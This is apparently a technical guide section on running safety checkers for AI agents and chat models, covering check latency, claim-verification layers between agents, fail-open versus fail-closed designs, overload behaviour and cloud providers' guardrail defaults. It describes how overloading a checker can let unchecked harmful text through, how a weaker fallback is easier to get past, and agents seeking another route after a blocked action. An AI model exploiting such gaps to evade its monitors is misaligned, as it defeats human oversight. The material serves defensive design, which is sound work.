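Checking every message catches problems earliest, but false alarms add up over a task as they do over the chunks of an answer. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 41% of harmless tasks would have at least one over 53 checks, compared with 2% over two checks. A false alarm doesn't have to end the task, though. *OSGuard* (2026) tests a checker for agents that operate a computer. When the checker blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The false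 alarm then adds one more agent step and one more check.

Checking time also depends on how finely the system divides the work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares checkers for robots in simulation and reports their total time per task, excluding the robot's own planning. Checkers that made one call to a small trained model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. A checker that reasoned about every low-level action took 22.81 seconds. Fixed rules that matched text and the state of the scene took almost no time.

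OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aims to monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. A monitor can avoid delaying a task by reading the record afterwards, but then it cannot stop a call that has already run.

### What checks on internal messages achieve

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how false claims spread when agents reuse one another's messages. They planted one plausible false claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of six popular multi-agent frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even in some systems with a reviewer agent.

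In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, a falsehood planted in the central agent reached the whole system. A falsehood planted in one of the workers reached only 9.7% of the system in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In the research task, this would favour checking the plan, because all ten researchers read it. That check adds 0.6 seconds.

Xie and colleagues then placed a checking layer between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Claims that contradict confirmed ones go back to the sender for correction. For claims it cannot settle this way, the layer has three modes, which the researchers compared on tasks with planted falsehoods:

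| How the layer treats uncertain claims | Usable results free of the falsehood | Time per such result | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them on with a warning | 88% | 149.7 s | 21,227 |
| Verifies those from central agents | 91% | 179.6 s | 30,844 |
| Verifies all of them | 93% | 217.9 s | 57,610 |

Verifying only the central agents' claims gave three of the five available percentage points, but took less than half of the extra time and used about a quarter of the extra tokens. Times varied by 40 to 54 seconds between runs, so the exact split is uncertain, but the pattern fits the results on position.

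The layer blocks individual claims and lets the rest of a message through. Xie and colleagues also tested AGrail, an existing checker that they adapted to judge whole messages. It kept the falsehood out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of results were both usable and free of the falsehood, because blocking whole messages often stopped the work. The researchers chose and adapted AGrail themselves, so its low score may partly reflect how they set it up.

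These experiments tested false statements, not dangerous content, so a checker for weapons instructions might behave differently. A falsehood becomes harder to remove as other agents build on it. When the researchers intervened at the second message, an average of one round of work already relied on the falsehood, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth message.

### Tool calls wait, but drafts can run ahead

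Much of the delay along a chain is avoidable, because the next model can often start before the checker finishes. For example, the system can send the planner's finished plan to the checker and the researchers at the same time, so the researchers start drafting their search queries during the check. They lose no time if the plan passes, and the system throws their drafts away if it fails.

If the next model drafts its output while the check runs, the time saved is the shorter of the two durations. When drafting takes two seconds and the check takes 0.6, the check adds no time to the task. When drafting takes only 0.2 seconds, the system saves 0.2 seconds and waits for the remaining 0.4.

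In the research task, running ahead removes the delay from checks on the plan and notes, provided that each next draft takes at least 0.6 seconds. Checking all 53 steps then adds 3.6 seconds instead of 4.8, the same delay as checking only the searches, report and email. The checker still does 31.8 seconds of work per task, so running ahead doesn't reduce the number of servers needed.

The generators sometimes write drafts that the system discards. If the checker blocks 5% of plans, this wastes an average of 0.3 seconds of drafting per plan, spread over ten researchers. Drafts are discarded more often where branches join. The writer starts from ten sets of notes, and if the checker blocks each set independently 5% of the time, it blocks at least one in 40% of tasks. The writer then has to redo at least the parts that used those notes.

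Drafts stay harmless only while the user doesn't see them, no tool acts on them, and the agent doesn't save them to a memory that other tasks read. If the checker blocks a draft, the system also has to return the next model to its state before it read the draft, or the rejected plan can still influence its later work.

A tool call with an outside effect has to wait for the verdict, because a sent email or a payment can't be fully undone, and a deleted file is recoverable only if someone kept a copy. Xie and colleagues tested a system with screening on and blocking off. Only 3.1% of its final results were free of the planted falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no protection, although it used the most tokens of any version in that comparison.

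Some tool calls fall between these cases because the system can run them in a copy of the environment. *AOSpec* (2026) does this to make agents faster, without any safety check. It predicts an agent's next action and runs it early in an isolated copy. It keeps the result only if the agent then chooses that action and the original environment has not changed since the copy was made.

A safety checker could use the same method without predicting the action, since the agent has already proposed it. While the checker reads a command that edits files, the system runs the command on a copy of the folder. If the checker approves the command, the copy replaces the original folder, and if the checker rejects it, the system deletes the copy. The system also has to isolate the command from the network, because it could otherwise send data out before the checker finishes.

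Running commands in copies of the environment works less well when agents share that environment. AOSpec discards all outstanding copies whenever one of them becomes the real version, because the others started from a state that is now out of date. If ten agents edit the same folder, each accepted edit forces the others to run their commands again. Giving each agent its own folder avoids most of these reruns, but the system has to merge the folders at the end.

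### Evidence from a study of agent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of organising agents and gives some evidence of what a central checkpoint achieves. Its current version covers 260 combinations of models, designs and tasks. The tasks include financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in a game.

In the independent design, three agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents, reviews what they return and can ask for more, for up to five rounds. The study also includes a single agent and a design in which agents debate with one another:

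| Design | Error amplification | Extra turns | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 4.4 | 285% | 46.3% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures are not ratios of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%. With an orchestrator, the failure rate was almost the same as for one agent.

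The checkpoint seems to recover roughly what the system lost by splitting the work, but the system takes nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The extra turns don't measure delay, because several agents can work at once and Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total number of tokens.

The orchestrator also plans the work and passes information between agents, so the study can't separate the value of its checking from that of its planning. The debating agents had no central checkpoint, yet did slightly better than the orchestrated ones. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between the designs, error amplification no longer predicted success (p = 0.66).

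Results also varied by task. In financial analysis, where the parts of a question are easy to separate, independent agents beat the single agent by 57% and orchestrated agents beat it by 81%. On a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did about as well as the single agent, while orchestrated agents did 19% worse.

These results all concern task errors, such as a wrong figure or a failed repair, and the study did not measure safety violations. An orchestrator that detects a contradiction between two financial reports may not detect that one of them contains private data, so the values 4.4 and 17.2 are weak evidence of how much harm a safety checker would stop.

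### One central checker or one for each model

A system can send every model's output to one shared checker or give each model its own. A shared checker pools the queues and keeps the policy in one place, but each check requires a network round trip. If that takes 20 milliseconds, the eight sequential checks in the research task add only 0.16 seconds of network time to 4.8 seconds of checking. If each check took 36 milliseconds, checking would take 0.29 seconds and the network would account for more than a third of the total delay.

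A checker beside each model avoids most of the travel time to a shared checker and can specialise. For example, a coding model's checker can be trained to recognise dangerous commands without any customer-service conversations in its training data. If the company runs the model itself, the checker can also be a probe that reads the model's activations. But each checker needs enough capacity for its model's busiest moment, and a new model goes unchecked until someone installs a checker for it.

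A shared checker has the same blind spots at every step. Suppose a harmful idea appears in the plan, the notes and the report, and the checker misses it 10% of the time. If it makes the same mistake at each step, the idea still gets through all three checks 10% of the time. Three different checkers, each with a 10% miss rate and independent errors, would let it through only 0.1% of the time. Real checkers would fall somewhere in between, and three copies of the same model would do little better than one.

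Separate checkers are weaker when the harm is spread over several models. In the salary example, each agent's checker sees only its own part. A shared checker receives all three parts, but it can connect them only if it keeps a record of each task and reads it at every check. If each of the 53 texts has 500 tokens, the checker must read about 716,000 tokens per task. Caching reduces this to 26,500 but ties the whole task to one server.

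A company can combine the two. In the research task, a small local checker that takes 36 milliseconds could judge the plan and the notes, and fixed rules could screen the searches for client names and passwords. A strong central checker with the record of the task would judge only the report and the email. Checking would then take about 1.6 seconds of model time per task instead of 31.8, and add about 1.3 seconds of delay instead of 4.8. The fixed rules are the weakest part, because a researcher could describe a confidential client in a search without using any word on the list.

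## What to do when the checker is overloaded or fails

When several models share one checker, a fault in it affects all their products at once. A team therefore has to decide in advance whether to block outputs that get no verdict in time (failing closed) or release them unchecked (failing open).

### Availability with a single checkpoint

Suppose the generator and the checker each work 99.9% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so each is down for about 43 of them. A system that fails closed needs both to work. If they fail independently, the system is available

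0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

of the time, and users lose about 86 minutes a month instead of 43. If the system fails open, users lose only the generator's 43 minutes, but for about another 43 they receive unchecked text.

The model and the checker may not fail independently. If they share a data centre, a power cut stops both at once, and monthly downtime is between 43 and 86 minutes. A second checker helps much more. If it also works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the first, both checkers are down together for only 2.6 seconds a month. But two copies that load the same faulty policy update will fail together, so a team should try each update on one copy first.

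### A one-minute fault and its backlog

Many faults remove only part of the capacity. Suppose 40 checks a second arrive at two servers, each of which completes 27.8 a second, the rate at 36 milliseconds per check. The servers are 72% busy. Then one of them stops for 60 seconds. The backlog grows to

(40 − 27.8) × 60 ≈ 733 checks

When the server returns, the pair can complete 55.6 checks a second while 40 new ones keep arriving, so clearing the backlog takes

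733 ÷ (55.6 − 40) ≈ 47 seconds

A one-minute fault therefore disrupts service for about 107 seconds. The longest wait is about 18 seconds, for a check that arrives 42 seconds into the fault.

Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. If traffic were 50 checks a second instead of 40, the backlog would reach 1,333 and take four minutes to clear. If there were three servers and one failed, the other two could handle all the traffic at either rate, and no lasting backlog would form.

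### How timeouts and retries enlarge the backlog

Suppose the code that calls the checker gives up on any check that has waited one second. In the example, waits pass one second about two seconds into the fault and stay above that limit until 44 seconds after the server returns. If the servers keep working through the queue in order, they spend that whole time on checks that the calling code has already abandoned. About 4,050 checks time out, although the servers were short of capacity for only 733.

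A server can avoid this by discarding expired checks before starting them. The queue then never holds more than about a second of work, about 700 checks get no verdict, and service returns to normal within about two seconds of the repair.

Retries can prolong the overload indefinitely. If each caller retries a timed-out check once and the servers still process the abandoned copies, arrivals double to 80 a second. The backlog reaches about 3,000 by the end of the minute. Even after the repair, the two servers together complete only 55.6 checks a second, so the backlog keeps growing until someone empties the queue or stops the callers.

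Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* recommends exponential backoff with jitter for its checker, Model Armor. A caller waits about one second before the first retry, two before the second and four before the third, up to a maximum of typically 32 or 64 seconds. It adds a random fraction of a second to each wait so that callers don't all retry at once. After a deadline, the caller stops trying.

Backoff works well when a fault is shorter than the waits between retries. In a longer overload, it spreads retries out but doesn't reduce their number much, so a system also needs a cap on retries. If retries in the example were capped at a tenth of new checks (an illustrative limit), arrivals would peak at 44 a second, and the two servers could clear the backlog after the repair.

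The waits also make retries less useful in a live conversation. Three retries on Google's schedule take at least seven seconds. AWS advises customers who have used up a per-minute quota to wait a full minute, which suits an overnight job better than a chat.

### What failing open and failing closed cost

Suppose the example system writes 2.5 answers a second, 1% of them are harmful, and the checker normally catches 90% of the harmful ones. Over the 43 minutes a month when the checker is down, the generator could write about 6,480 answers. Failing open would release about 58 harmful answers that the checker would have stopped. Failing closed would block those 58 along with about 6,400 harmless ones.

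With these invented figures, failing closed is worth it if releasing one harmful answer is worse than withholding about 110 harmless ones. That seems plausible for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but doubtful for mild rudeness.

The calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more common during a failure than at other times. That assumption is unsafe if the system fails open, because anyone who can add enough load to make checks time out can send a harmful request at that moment, without having to fool the checker. If the system fails closed, the same attack causes an outage, which is damaging but visible, and no unchecked output is released.

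Limiting how much checking each user can demand reduces the danger in both cases. These limits matter more when applications share a quota. According to Google Cloud, all the applications in a project draw on one quota, so a burst in one can leave another without checks.

### Other responses to overload

During most overloads the checker can still check some outputs, so a team has more choices than releasing everything or blocking everything. The table shows how eight responses would work in the minute when one of the two servers is down. The generator would normally write 150 answers in that minute.

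| Response | Cost in service | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed on each late check | Nearly all answers cut off | None |
| Fail open on each late check | None | About 3 checks in 10 skipped |
| Refuse new answers early | About 46 answers refused | None |
| Serve urgent traffic first | Other work up to 46 seconds late | None |
| Switch to a weaker checker | Possibly more false alarms | More harm missed |
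| Shorten answers | Answers about a third shorter | None |
| Check longer chunks | Text arrives a quarter of a second later | None |
| Release now, review later | None | Unchecked text visible for up to 18 seconds |

Failing closed on each late check can stop nearly every answer, because an answer needs all 16 of its checks. If three checks in ten fail at random, only 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%, of answers are delivered in full. Refusing some requests before the generator starts loses far fewer answers. The remaining server can fully check about 104 answers in the minute, so the system turns away 46 requests and finishes the rest. The generator also avoids writing text that nobody will receive. In practice the system should admit slightly fewer than 104 requests, because a server at full capacity builds up a queue.

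Serving urgent traffic first works when enough of the traffic can wait. Suppose 24 of the 40 checks a second come from live chat and 16 from summaries that people will read the next day. The remaining server can handle all the chat, so only the summaries are delayed. If all the traffic were live chat, prioritizing it would not help.

A weaker fallback checker must have its model loaded before the fault occurs. The hypothetical 12-millisecond checker from the cascade example could handle all 40 checks a second on one server at 48% utilization. A cascade that loses its strong checker can also block everything the weaker one flags. With the error rates in that example, it would stop 90% of harmful texts and wrongly block 9% of harmless ones. A fallback that releases more harmful text has the same weakness as failing open, because an attacker who can overload the strong checker then has to get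 past only the weaker one.

Of the options in the table, longer chunks offer the best tradeoff. Going from ten tokens to twenty halves the number of checks, so the one remaining server is only as busy as each of the two was before the fault. This assumes that a check takes about as long on the longer chunk, which is reasonable for a checker that caches the earlier text. At 40 tokens a second, each chunk takes half a second to write instead of a quarter. Shortening answers by a third would only just bring the load down to the server's limit, and users would lose part of what they asked for.

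Releasing text and reviewing it later is a form of failing open that keeps a record, so the application can still warn the user or suspend an account if the review finds a problem.

### What the cloud providers do

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure fails open on ordinary requests, meaning that a request still completes without filtering if the built-in filter is down or can't finish in time. The response carries the normal success code, but an error inside it indicates that the contents are not filtered. Checking for that error, as Microsoft advises, lets an application block the answer and so fail closed. If an application looks only at the success code, it will show unfiltered text without anyone noticing.

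Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, which developers use to build search tools and assistants, lets them choose what happens when Model Armor fails to process a request. The API rejects the request by default, but developers can set it to let the request proceed unchanged.

Amazon Bedrock is harder to classify because AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes how its guardrails check text as the model writes it, but does not specify what happens if a guardrail times out. A team that relies on Bedrock should test this. AWS also sells checks as separate calls, most recently in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The developer's own code has to handle errors from these calls, so the developer decides what happens when a check fails, perhaps without realising it.

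The three companies compare as follows:

| | Default request limits | If the filter fails | Streaming modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 1,000 per 10 seconds for the separate checking service | Releases the answer with an error notice | Buffered (default), asynchronous |
| Amazon Bedrock | 1,500 a minute or 50 a second, depending on the function | Rejects calls over the limit; timeouts not specified | Synchronous (default), asynchronous |
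| Google Model Armor | 1,200 a minute per project | Rejects the request by default in Discovery Engine | Buffered, real-time |

The Azure limit comes from a version of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* from about 2024 and may have changed. The higher Bedrock figure applies to two US regions, where AWS doubled the limit from 25, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025). Google's default quota is 1,200 checks a minute, which covers only 75 answers of 16 chunks each and is half of what the example's 40 checks a second would need. Customers can ask Google for a higher quota.

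Length limits can also leave text unchecked. Most filters in Google's Model Armor read up to 65,536 tokens. If a text is longer and the filter finds nothing, Model Armor marks the check as skipped. An application that blocks only when the filter reports a match would release the text, so its code needs a rule for skipped checks.

### Small chunks and quotas

AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a scenario in which a guardrail interrupts a working model. Fifteen developers use a coding assistant at once, and each function it writes is about 5,000 characters long. By default, Bedrock checks the output every 50 characters, or about 100 times per function. The calls exceed the quota, and code generation stops partway through.

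AWS puts the load at 1,500 checks a second, which would require each developer's model to write a whole function every second. At 40 tokens a second and four characters per token, a function takes about 31 seconds, so the fifteen sessions together make about 48 checks a second. AWS's figure is about thirty times too high, but its conclusion holds because 48 checks a second is still close to the limit of 50.

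AWS recommends checking every 1,000 characters, which cuts 100 checks to five. In synchronous mode, the developer would then see new code about every six seconds. AWS also suggests skipping the intermediate text and checking the finished code before the assistant saves it. Its sample program splits each file into 1,000-character pieces with no overlap, so the checker could miss a password split between two pieces. Repeating some text from one piece in the next, as NVIDIA's toolkit does, would fix that.

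### Asynchronous modes under load

Azure and Bedrock by default hold text back until the filter has passed it. Their asynchronous modes show text while the filter runs, as OpenAI's toolkit does when streaming. Microsoft's *Content streaming* says Azure will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly six seconds of output at 40 tokens a second. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock blocks later chunks once it finds a problem but cannot mask personal information.

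In 2023 Microsoft gave the asynchronous mode only to approved customers because it could show harmful text (Microsoft, 2023). Any customer can now turn it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, passes on users' advice to switch to this mode when Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. A developer who switches to get smoother text also loses the visible sign that the filter has fallen behind.

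Azure's asynchronous stream reports how much of the text the filter has checked. An application could compare that amount with the text on the screen and stop displaying new text when the gap grows too large. Text would stream normally except for pauses during an overload.

### Outages on record

The clearest case of a checker slowing a working model is an undated incident at OpenAI. Its moderation service, which classifies content as harmful or harmless, developed a fault. OpenAI reported that the fault slowed its image generator DALL·E and the Labs website.

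Three other incidents fit the same pattern but don't prove it. OpenAI's *Elevated API Errors* (2023) records errors in the moderation service on 14 December 2023 while other services slowed down. OpenAI's *High error rate for Dall-e & Moderation API* (2024) reports that DALL·E and the moderation service failed together for 20 minutes in December 2024, and they failed together again in April 2025. OpenAI gave no cause for any of the three, so a fault elsewhere may have affected the moderation service and the others.

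The moderation service has also had trouble on its own. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) describes raised error rates that lasted about 36 hours on 1 and 2 November 2025. OpenAI did not publish the rate, but a 2% failure rate throughout would have used up the 43 minutes of downtime a month that 99.9% availability allows. In April 2026, OpenAI ended another period of errors and delays by adding capacity, and warned that requests might still time out during the recovery. Pingoru's copy of the incident log, *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), dates it to 23 April and shows that it lasted a little over an hour.

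These incidents all come from one company, whose notices don't describe what happened inside the applications that depended on the service. They still show that a team should plan for a checker that returns errors for hours, as well as one that stops completely.

### Matching the response to the traffic

For ordinary chat, a team can start with measures that don't reduce safety, such as checking longer chunks, giving live users priority, and refusing some new requests early with a message that the service is busy. If that isn't enough, a weaker checker is better than none. Releasing text and reviewing it later may be acceptable for an internal writing tool. Microsoft similarly recommends asynchronous filtering for internal development tools and creative writing, and its buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

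On high-risk topics such as biological weapons, the system should fail closed (block unchecked outputs), especially since attackers have a reason to cause the overload. But the system may need the checker to recognise the topic. A team can instead apply the rule to a whole application, such as a laboratory assistant, or run a small topic filter on separate hardware so that it doesn't fail along with the checker.

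Payments, deletions and emails should also wait for the checker's verdict. The system can put these checks at the front of the queue and hold each action until the checker recovers, because an email sent 18 seconds late is rarely a problem. Microsoft's agent service can check a tool call before it runs, though this feature is still in preview. Microsoft warns that an agent's own guardrail completely replaces its model's guardrail, so unless someone adds the tool-call check to the agent's guardrail, the calls run unchecked even when the checker is working.

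An agent also needs to be able to tell a timeout from a refusal. If it receives the same error for both, it may take a timeout to mean that the action is forbidden and look for another way to do the task. Each new attempt adds another check to a queue that is already too long.
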